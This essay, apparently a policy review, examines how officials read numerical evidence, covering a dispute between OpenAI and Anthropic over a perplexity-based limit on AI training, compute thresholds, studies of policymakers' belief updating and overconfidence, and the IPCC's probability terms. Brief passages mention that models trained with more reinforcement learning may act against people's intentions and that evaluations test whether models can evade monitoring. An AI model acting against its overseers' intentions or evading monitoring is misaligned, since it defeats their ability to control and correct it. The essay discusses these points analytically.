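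The chart can also mislead someone who doesn't know what it leaves out. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. On this measure AI seems to have barely improved, although the models became much more capable. The measure, perplexity, covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as solving a problem or writing code that works.

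This gap was the main point of Anthropic's reply on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss "an excellent research tool" but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures behind the first drawback. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

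The second drawback is that companies could game the measure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's argument that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover imagine an extremely capable model built without using the letter Z (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). It would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit.

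Kaplan also expects that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. If he is right, a rule that covers only pretraining, because regulators can count it, would make reinforcement learning more dangerous.

The dispute does not show that either scientist has quantification fixation. Pachocki also asked for other measurements, and Larsen and colleagues note that he listed progress outside pretraining among the problems with his proposal. Kaplan wants to add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. They disagree about what to count, and both work for companies that a limit would restrict. A separate problem with Kaplan's capability scores is that the tests may not measure what they are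 supposed to.

### The case for a rule that people can check

A limit that misses half the problem could still do some good. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and estimated that, when their perplexity stays the same, they improve about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if a limit led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

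The strongest argument for a numerical limit is that people can tell when someone has broken it. A promise not to build a model until it is safe allows endless argument over what "safe" means. Larsen and colleagues consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They think such a limit would be good, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI.

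Even so, comparing perplexity between companies takes some work. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 2. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into four, their losses per token are 1 and 0.5. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit on loss per token would put Anthropic closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct for.

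Training operations are easier to check, and some laws already use them. The European Union's line of 10^25 operations is an example. A company that runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, with each chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, performs

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

operations, just enough to cross it. The company can do this sum before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of chips and electricity. Nobody has to agree on what counts as intelligence or danger.

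However, the link between operations and capability weakens as companies find better training methods. According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, calls this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that the disclosure covers only most of the models, so the most powerful ones may have used more. The disclosure also matters less for the European threshold, which is ten times lower. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity a much better guide than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using that power more efficiently.

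A poor measure does less harm in a rule where crossing a threshold only triggers a closer inspection, because the inspectors can examine everything the measure leaves out. When staying under the threshold counts as permission to proceed, no one is required to examine those omissions.

Pachocki's proposal sets a numerical limit for when to stop but gives no number for when to resume. His example of a milestone that would be sufficient for resuming is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning, but he does not say how well it would have to work. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. Regulators could therefore check fairly easily whether a company had reached the limit, but would have to judge for themselves whether it was safe to go further.

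## How officials take in numerical evidence

Regulators deciding whether a company may exceed a limit must weigh new figures against what they already believe. Most experiments on how people read numbers use students or online workers. Officials might do better, since they read evidence as part of their job and are accountable for the results. Researchers have tested officials who deal with foreign aid, city services and national security.

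### How far a new result should move a belief

Suppose an official thinks a programme will raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, and then a study finds a rise of 5. How far the official should move depends on how sure they were and how noisy the study is. Statisticians measure both with the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation and grows as an estimate becomes less certain. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, probability theory gives this rule:

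new mean = old mean + k × (result − old mean)

k = prior variance / (prior variance + study variance)

The prior is what the official believed before seeing the study, and the posterior is what they believe afterwards. The weight k is 0 for someone who ignores the study and 1 for someone who adopts its result outright. Statisticians call someone who follows the rule exactly a Bayesian.

If an official's estimate is 2, with a variance of 1, and a study reports 5 with a variance of 0.25, the study should get a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the estimate should rise to 4.4. If the study's variance is 4, its weight should be only 1/5 = 0.2 and the estimate should rise to 2.6. Variance neglect, which means taking too little account of how uncertain a result is, makes these weights more similar. An official who gave the precise study 0.6 and the noisy one 0.4 would end up at 3.8 and 3.2, so two studies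 of very different quality would lead to similar estimates.

Neglecting a study's noise also makes people overconfident. After the noisy study, the variance of the official's belief should fall from 1 to 0.8. If the official treats the study as though its variance were 1 instead of 4, it falls to 0.5. If a precise study with a variance of 0.25 follows, the official will give it a weight of 0.67 when the correct weight is 0.76. Early, noisy results can therefore make people slower to learn from better ones.

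### Officials at development workshops

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested how closely officials follow this rule. Participants were recruited mainly at week-long workshops where the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank pair government officials with researchers to plan evaluations of aid programmes. Interviews could only take place during breaks, and 162 of 526 eligible attendees (31%) took part. Further interviews, by video call and at tables near the two banks' cafeterias, brought the total to about 400 participants. Only a fifth of them were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The others were researchers or staff of the banks and aid agencies.

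Each person estimated how much two imaginary programmes would raise school enrolment. One provided school meals, and the other made conditional cash transfers, which pay families who meet conditions such as keeping a child in school. Respondents spread their probability over 15 ranges of possible effect, which showed how sure they were as well as what they expected. They then saw imaginary study results that lay partly above or partly below their own estimate, with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Afterwards they spread their probability again, and Vivalt and Coville calculated the weight k that each person had given the new results.

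Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more confident in them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. As a group, their estimates had a similar spread to the results of 36 studies of cash transfers. But each policymaker's range was narrow, so Vivalt and Coville suspect that individual policymakers were overconfident.

Respondents changed their beliefs more in response to good news. The odds that someone gave the new results at least half the weight were about twice as high when the results beat their expectations as when they fell short. If officials read AI evidence the same way, a clean test result may reassure them more than an equally strong bad result alarms them, though some officials might consider the alarming result good news.

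The evidence for variance neglect is weaker. Relative to the ideal weight, respondents gave results with wide intervals about 0.12 more weight than results with narrow ones. This difference was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. The data were also noisy, and 45% of the calculated weights fell outside the 0 to 1 range, where they are hard to interpret. Online workers who did a similar task showed clear neglect in all three versions.

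Vivalt and Coville simulated how someone with the typical respondent's biases would update after reading six more studies. This person would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. Their 95% credible interval, the range they think has a 95% chance of containing the true effect, would be 2.2 points wide, 31% narrower than the Bayesian's 3.2. Vivalt and Coville warn against relying too heavily on these figures, because they depend on the starting beliefs and on what the studies find.

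Policymakers were not significantly more biased than researchers. The study included only about 80 policymakers, so it could have missed a moderate difference, but it found no evidence that a researcher's training protects against these errors.

Uncertainty did affect how respondents allocated real money. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that Vivalt and Coville would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. Cash transfers received 36% on average. People who saw wide intervals gave them 8.4 percentage points less and gave research 5.7 points more. By comparison, raising the reported effect of the transfers by one percentage point added 7.1 points to their share. Vivalt and Coville calculate that the wide intervals would have reduced the transfers' share by 14.5 points if respondents had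 read them correctly, though this figure also depends on their model.

The updating rule assumes that the reader knows a study's variance. Nobody knows it for an expert panel's estimate of AI catastrophe, because an interval like the one around Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% covers only part of the uncertainty. Suppose an estimate's reported variance is 0.25, but its true variance is 4 once the omitted uncertainty is included. A perfect Bayesian who trusts the reported figure will give the estimate a weight of 0.8 when it deserves 0.2. A reader who neglects variance and gives it 0.6 will be closer to the right weight. Teaching officials to read intervals correctly could therefore make their judgments worse when the intervals are too narrow.

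### Sample sizes and large effects

Vivalt and Coville ran a separate experiment with 877 online workers to find out why people neglect variance. Each worker had 100 tokens and could bid for the results of a study before making a guess that might earn a bonus. A more precise study helps more, so bids should fall steeply as precision falls. The table compares the average bids, in tokens, with what a Bayesian with the same beliefs would have bid.

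| | Most precise study | Least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| A Bayesian's bid | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| Bid after seeing a 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Bid after seeing the sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

Participants' bids varied about a seventh as much as they should have when they saw confidence intervals, and about a third as much as they should have when they saw sample sizes. They also paid more for a study with a 99% interval than for an equally precise study with a 95% interval, which suggests they did not understand what the percentage meant.

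Sample sizes may help less when they are one detail among many. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) surveyed 1,713 employees of American cities and counties. Each employee compared pairs of imaginary programmes, such as ones to reduce evictions, in tables that could cover 15 features, including the effect, the evaluation method, the sample size, the cost and the political support. Spohn and colleagues varied the features at random and asked which programme, if any, the employee would recommend.

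Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Raising the sample from about 20 participants to about 5,000 added only 3.2 points, and a statistically significant result added 4.2 points compared with an insignificant one. Officials were not reliably more likely to recommend programmes tested in a randomised experiment than those assessed by a focus group. The online workers had little but the study's precision to go on, while these officials had a full table to read, which is more like a ministerial briefing on AI.

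Officials also rated research more highly when it reported a large effect, by about a third of a standard deviation for internal validity (how far a study supports its own conclusion) and about a sixth for how well the result would hold elsewhere. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. Some of the inference may be reasonable, since chance rarely produces a large effect in a big study. But officials gave large effects as much weight in their recommendations when the evidence came from a focus group as when it came from an experiment. This is close to the error of overrating the knowledge behind a number, though here the cause was the number's size rather than its precision.

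The way researchers expressed an effect also mattered. In the imaginary city, the eviction rate was 6%, with a standard deviation of 3 points across similar cities. A fall to 4.5% can be described as 1.5 percentage points, half a standard deviation, or 25%. Officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when they saw the percentage change than when they saw percentage points or standard deviations. An AI company that cuts a model's rate of dangerous answers from 2% to 1% can likewise accurately report a 50% reduction.

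Only 0.7% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part. Most participants were front-line staff or lower-level managers, and 2.5% were elected officials. People who answer a survey about research probably care more about research than their colleagues do, so a lack of interest is unlikely to explain the participants' indifference to method.

### The illusion of rigour

Intelligence agencies have long worried that numbers make guesses look scientific. A 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate avoided them because they "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihoods as percentages. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this worry on 407 national security officials at two military colleges, most of them US officers at or just below the rank of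 colonel.

The officials read about decisions such as whether to send special forces to rescue hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site, and others read that there was a 65% chance they were there. Both versions included a warning that the analysts' judgments were subjective and their information incomplete. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, officials who saw the percentage should have been more willing to act and less interested in waiting for more information.

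The opposite happened among 199 officials at Air University. Their average support for the raid, on a seven-point scale, was 5.33 when the evidence was given in words and 4.52 when it was given in numbers. Average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Each difference is a little under half a standard deviation.

The other 208 officials, at the National War College, read three stories, each in either a more promising or a less promising version. Numbers lowered their support for action by only 0.10 points overall, well within the range of chance, but by 0.92 points in the version of the hostage story that Air University had also used. Among 1,458 online workers, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points across all the stories. Numbers did not reliably increase support for action in any of these groups.

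This is the strongest evidence against the illusion of rigour, because it shows how real officials would choose. However, the words and the numbers may not have described the same mission. In the hostage story, harm to civilians was "unlikely" in one version and had a 35% chance in the other. Readers typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, according to Mosteller and Youtz's review of how people interpret such words, a review that Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper.

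According to the same review, "likely" means about 69% and "very likely" about 85%. The numerical version gave a 65% chance of finding the hostages and an 80% chance of then getting them out alive. The chance of a successful rescue would therefore be about 59% in words (0.69 × 0.85) and 52% in numbers (0.65 × 0.80). Officials who preferred the mission when it was described in words may simply have thought it was safer and more likely to work. But they also saw a scale running from "remote" to "almost certainly", which may have brought their reading of the words closer to the numbers.

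Collins and Mandel's work on financial advisers suggests that words can also sound like advice. Officials may be more cautious when given numbers because numbers sound less like a recommendation. If so, it would not matter how rigorous the analysts seem.

Friedman and colleagues measured the illusion by its consequences and did not ask how much the officials thought the analysts knew. An official could believe that 65% came from careful analysis and therefore worry about the 35% chance that the hostages were elsewhere. The experiment also compared numbers with words, not 65% with 64.7%, so it does not contradict the laboratory finding that exact figures make a speaker seem more knowledgeable than round ones.

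Numbers made officials less keen on a raid and more inclined to wait. In AI policy, it is often unclear which choice is the cautious one, so the same reaction might lead one minister to delay the release of a powerful model and another to delay a rule that would restrict it.

### When officials make the estimates

Officials also form their own estimates from what they read. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the National War College officials to judge how likely it was that each of 35 claims about world affairs was true or would come true. Some officials answered in percentages, and others chose from seven phrases.

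Friedman and colleagues graded the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases. Their answers were an average of 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 for the officials who used phrases, and this extra certainty accounted for the difference in accuracy. Other ways of translating the phrases into numbers gave gaps of 6% to 11%. Most of the gap came from the weakest forecasters, and Friedman and colleagues found no significant difference among the better half.

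Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later reported on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. The average Brier score for such answers is

0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 ≈ 0.35,

which is worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50%. Over the whole survey, 68% of the officials would have done better by answering 50% every time. They could tell likely statements from unlikely ones, but they were so overconfident that this knowledge did them little good. A group of 775 people from outside government who took one of the surveys was about as overconfident.

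The officials were, if anything, more overconfident about the future than about present facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder. They also tended to favor whichever claim they were asked to judge. When some officials judged a claim and others judged its exact opposite, the two average probabilities added up to 110% instead of 100%. A regulator who asks how likely a model is to be dangerous may therefore give a higher estimate of danger than one who asks how likely it is to be safe.

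Friedman found that officials were overconfident in words as well as in numbers, and concluded that the format made no meaningful difference. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that percentages made overconfidence worse. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 57% for the 90% judgments, because "almost certain" on a scale of seven equal steps covers everything from about 86% to 100%, including claims that an official did not doubt at all.

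Both findings can be true if officials are very overconfident in either format and percentages make the weaker forecasters somewhat worse. The 2017 experiment is better evidence of how much the format matters, because it scored words and percentages on a common scale. The later study, with 13,480 judgments in words, better supports the conclusion that avoiding numbers would not eliminate overconfidence.

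Friedman gave a randomly chosen group of officials two minutes of training that showed them how overconfident earlier officials had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. Even after training, the average official did worse than someone who always says 50%. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman could not measure how long the benefit lasts.

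Friedman advises officials to correct other people's advice in the same way, and to treat an outcome that seems unlikely as having a chance closer to 40% than 10%. This suits intuitive answers to questions like those in the survey, but it would work poorly for estimates of rare disasters. An official who applied it to an estimated 5% chance of an AI catastrophe would raise the estimate several times over without any new evidence about AI.

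### Expert information and legislators

Politicians may have more reason than civil servants to resist unwelcome evidence. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave local and state policymakers across the United States established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats, but the policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence in either case. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's code and got nearly identical results. This supports the calculations but does not show that a new group of policymakers would respond the same way.

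Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes another experiment, in which strong evidence raised policymakers' support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the policy was cash transfers, the strong evidence came from scholarly reviews of American programmes.

Officials in these experiments were right to change their beliefs, because the evidence was good. Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe have much less evidence to support them. Officials who follow experts on a settled question might follow them just as far on an unsettled one. Spohn and colleagues found that evaluation methods hardly matter to officials, which gives some reason to expect this.

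Legislators seem to have no special skill at judging numerical evidence. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (Zelizer, Kirkland and Dorssom, 2025) compared legislators' beliefs about how policy proposals would affect government finances with those of a large sample of the public. The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased, but became more accurate when they read expert research. Legislators largely resembled the public in what they knew, how much they learned and how much they used that knowledge to judge the proposals.

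This makes experiments on the public more useful for understanding legislators than one might expect. Vivalt and Coville's comparison with online workers and Friedman's comparison with people outside government also support this conclusion.

By the time they voted on bills, however, legislators appeared to rely on accurate beliefs. Zelizer and his co-authors attribute this to legislative institutions and processes rather than superior reasoning. Hearings and staff work can correct a member's mistake about the cost of a bill because someone can estimate that cost reasonably well. They can't correct a mistake about the probability of an AI catastrophe in the same way, although members could learn from them how weak the evidence is.

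*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on legislators and AI. In late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails contained expert information, others contained a narrative, and those sent to a comparison group contained only background on the think tank. The expert information came with fact sheets, and the narratives included the story of Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar.

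Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the background email, and narratives raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff consider the two equally effective. They counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on a link to further material or registered for or attended the webinar. A click shows that a legislator or an aide was interested, but not that they believed what they read or came away with a better idea of how much experts know.

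Both percentages are relative to the comparison group. If 5 offices in 100 would have engaged anyway, a 28% increase raises that to 6.4 in 100. The experiment compared fact-based information with stories and did not test the same facts with and without figures, so it does not isolate the effect of numbers.

Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy. Legislators new to AI may therefore be among the most interested readers of material about it, and they have had the least practice questioning the figures.

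None of these experiments varied the size, precision or format of AI risk estimates shown to officials, so their effect on officials' beliefs has to be inferred from other subjects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured beliefs about AI catastrophe directly, but among the audience of a public event at Harvard. At the event, Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Kestin put counterarguments to him.

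The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 percentage points. Those 15 people's confidence in their own estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

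The audience had chosen to attend, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The newcomers had just heard new arguments, so some extra confidence was reasonable. But they became surer of a probability after about an hour of discussion. A first briefing on AI risk could have the same effect on an official, whether or not it contained a number.

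## Words, ranges and confidence levels in climate assessment

Analysts who fear that a number would make a guess look scientific can instead use a verbal probability, such as "likely" or "a fair chance", but readers then have to work out what the phrase means. Climate scientists have been trying to solve this problem since about 2000. They have also had to warn governments about a danger whose probability they could not estimate.

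### "A fair chance of success"

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written report gave the plan "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would understand this as "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. He approved the invasion, and Castro's forces defeated it within three days.

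The account comes from a 1979 book by Peter Wyden, and Gray was recalling events from about 16 years earlier. Nobody knows whether "30%" would have changed Kennedy's decision. But the misunderstanding was hard to catch because the phrase seemed clear to both men, so neither had a reason to ask about it.

Expressing probabilities in words also loses information. Friedman, Baker and their co-authors studied 888,328 percentage forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded the forecasts as if the volunteers had chosen from seven phrases, so that 60% and 70% became the same answer. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and not only for extreme probabilities or events in the near future, so the volunteers' finer distinctions reflected some knowledge.

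This seems to conflict with Friedman's experiment at the National War College, where officials who answered in percentages did worse than those who chose phrases. But the volunteers had each made at least 25 forecasts in a year, so they had more practice than the officials.

### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its 195 member governments negotiate each report's summary for policymakers line by line, as the IPCC's workshop *Background material* (2026) explains, so officials help choose the words they later have to interpret. The scientists who draft the reports follow the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which sets out two scales.

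The likelihood scale describes the probability of an outcome. "Virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. Some ranges overlap, so an event with a probability of 95% is both likely and very likely. When authors know enough to give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give it without the likelihood term.

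The confidence scale describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a confidence level from "very low" to "very high", using judgment rather than a formula. The IPCC uses this scale to report uncertainty about the quality of the underlying knowledge, which van der Bles and her co-authors call indirect uncertainty.

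Mastrandrea and colleagues write that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". In the IPCC's 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about an eight in ten chance of being correct, which made it easy to confuse with likelihood. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) explains that one goal of the new guidance was to separate confidence from likelihood more clearly.

The scale authors may use depends on how much they know. If they barely understand a process or cannot measure it, they should describe the evidence and the agreement without assigning a level of confidence. If they know the direction of a change or its rough size, they can add a level of confidence. They should give the probability of an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they need not state the confidence. They should not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance,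 because the phrase means that the odds are roughly even. An AI expert who answers 50% because they have no idea would be breaking this rule.

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) quotes the IPCC as saying it is "very unlikely that the AMOC will undergo an abrupt transition or collapse" this century "for the scenarios considered (high confidence)".

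"Very unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 10%, but a government might ignore a 0.1% chance and prepare for a 9% one. "For the scenarios considered" limits the claim to the future emissions paths that the scientists examined. "Abrupt transition" doesn't specify how large or how fast the change would have to be, so two readers who agree on the probability might still disagree about what would count as the event.

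"High confidence" means the authors think they have good evidence and broad agreement for the whole claim. It does not lower the probability further, although someone reading quickly might think it does. Under the 2010 guidance, the authors could have left it out, because a probability for an event should already imply high confidence.

### How readers interpret the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as intended. They paid 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants used a slider to mark the probability they thought the IPCC meant. One group had no guide to the terms, and another could open the IPCC's table of ranges. A third group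 saw the official range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

When the sentences contained no ranges, 53% of the estimates fell outside the official ranges, generally because they were too close to 50%. The median estimate for "very unlikely", which officially means no more than 10%, was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". A quarter of the participants thought "very likely" meant less than 70%.

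The table helped only a little. Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities that the authors might have meant. Among people who could open the table, 13.5% of these intervals fell entirely within the official range, compared with 6.1% among people without it.

Printing the range beside the word worked better, reducing the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, still above the limit printed in the sentence. Budescu and colleagues had altered four of the sentences to use each term equally often, which made some hard to follow. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heatwaves would not become more frequent. But estimates did not differ systematically between sentences with the same term, so the double negatives probably explain little of the error.

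Budescu and other colleagues repeated the comparison with almost 11,000 members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. Each participant read eight IPCC sentences, either with access to the table or with the range beside each term. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the share of estimates that fell within the official range.

| Term | Official range | With the table | With the range beside the word |
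|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

Printing the range raised the average share of estimates that matched the IPCC's meaning from 27% to 40% across the four terms. It helped most with the extreme terms, roughly doubling the share. Those terms have the narrowest ranges, so readers' estimates can more easily fall outside them. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority of participants took "very likely" in one sentence to mean around 70%.

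Readers tend to interpret probability terms as closer to 50% than intended, which makes remote dangers seem more likely and near-certain ones less likely. A minister who reads that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely" may therefore imagine a chance of one in five or one in three, when the intended meaning was less than one in ten. People may also interpret the same word differently depending on how serious the outcome seems, as Mastrandrea and colleagues acknowledge.

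Officials who work with IPCC reports may know the scale better than these participants did. But a minister who sees one quoted sentence in a briefing has no table, like the least informed group in the first experiment. The minister is more likely to see the range if the sentence includes it.

### Definitions taken from readers

If people do not adopt the IPCC's official meanings for probability phrases, the IPCC could change the meanings to match how people already understand the phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such a vocabulary from the answers of about 340 Americans in the multi-country study. These participants had given the lowest, highest and best probability for each of four phrases, shown outside any sentence.

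The more successful of their two methods turns each person's three answers into a curve showing how well every probability fits the phrase. It then averages the curves and assigns each probability to the phrase that fits it best. In the resulting vocabulary, "very unlikely" means 0–15%, "unlikely" 15–40%, "likely" 40–75% and "very likely" 75–100%.

Ho and colleagues tested these ranges against British and Australian participants' readings of the IPCC sentences. The new ranges contained 50% of the British estimates and 45% of the Australian ones, while the IPCC's ranges contained 27% and 25%. The result is more impressive because the participants had access to the IPCC's table and had never seen the new one.

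Part of the improvement, however, comes from widening the extreme ranges. "Very likely" now covers 25 percentage points instead of 10, so more estimates fall within it, but the term is less informative to an official. The new vocabulary would also let scientists call an event "likely" when its probability was 45%, which may be a poor choice for a government report even if it matches what people mean on average.

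A second study by Ho and colleagues used 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to build a vocabulary and 27 British analysts to test it. The new ranges matched 79% of the British analysts' judgments, compared with 53% for the official US vocabulary and 56% for the one used by their employer, Britain's Defence Intelligence. For most phrases, their judgments fitted the US definitions better than the British ones, so their employer's vocabulary had not determined how they understood the words. The samples were small. Analysts are closer to policymakers than students are, though they write such assessments more often than they act on them.

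In 2016 Budescu advised the IPCC to redefine its terms so that they did not overlap and to print a numerical range each time it used a term. Authors with better evidence could narrow the range, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)". Participants in the Illinois experiment gave narrower answers when they saw narrower ranges. The IPCC could print ranges without changing its definitions, and there is more evidence for printing ranges than for adopting new definitions.

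### Whether likelihood and confidence stay separate

The two scales are useful only if people treat them separately, and IPCC authors often do not. Kause and colleagues surveyed scientists contributing to the Sixth Assessment, the round of reports that the IPCC completed in 2023. They asked what range of probabilities best represented "likely" and "very unlikely" when each term was paired with high or medium confidence. The official range for a likelihood term is the same at every level of confidence.

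At high confidence, 50% of the authors' ranges for "likely" lay within the official range, compared with 18% at medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the share fell from 42% to 20%. Medium confidence moved the authors' ranges towards 50% and widened them by a few percentage points. Many of the 346 authors who opened the survey skipped questions, so those who finished may have been unusually interested in the subject.

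Authors can reasonably widen a range when the evidence behind it is weak, but readers cannot tell whether they have already done so. Suppose a team thinks an outcome is very likely, but writes "likely" because it doubts its models, and then adds "medium confidence" for the same reason. An official who lowers the probability again on reading "medium confidence" will have counted those doubts twice.

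*Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood, 2020) examined three special reports published after the 2010 guidance and found that authors increasingly used confidence terms. Kause and colleagues cite Janzwood's interviews, in which some authors treated likelihood and confidence as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate judgment of the quality of a likelihood estimate. One participant in Kause and colleagues' survey refused to use either scale and reported only the evidence and the agreement, because combining them into one level of confidence hid too much.

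The same confusion affects intelligence reports. In January 2017 US agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. Friedman, Baker and their co-authors point out that its glossary defined words for probability but its key judgments used none of them. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation had "high confidence" that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable or only thought the evidence weaker.

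Little of this research tests how officials interpret the confidence and likelihood scales together. But if many of the scientists who write the reports let the confidence level change how they interpret the probability, a minister with less training in the system is unlikely to treat the two separately without help.

### The ice that a range left out

Scientists sometimes know that a process could cause great harm but cannot put a probability on it. The IPCC faced this problem with the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. Its 2007 report projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending largely on emissions. These figures included ice flowing into the sea at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003. They excluded any future rapid change in that flow because models could not yet reproduce the acceleration already seen in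 some glaciers.

The IPCC stated in the heading of its table that the sea level ranges excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. It calculated that the upper figures would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if the extra flow grew in line with temperature, and said it could not rule out larger values. It later warned that the upper ends of the ranges were not upper bounds. But anyone who quoted only "0.18 to 0.59 metres" left out that warning.

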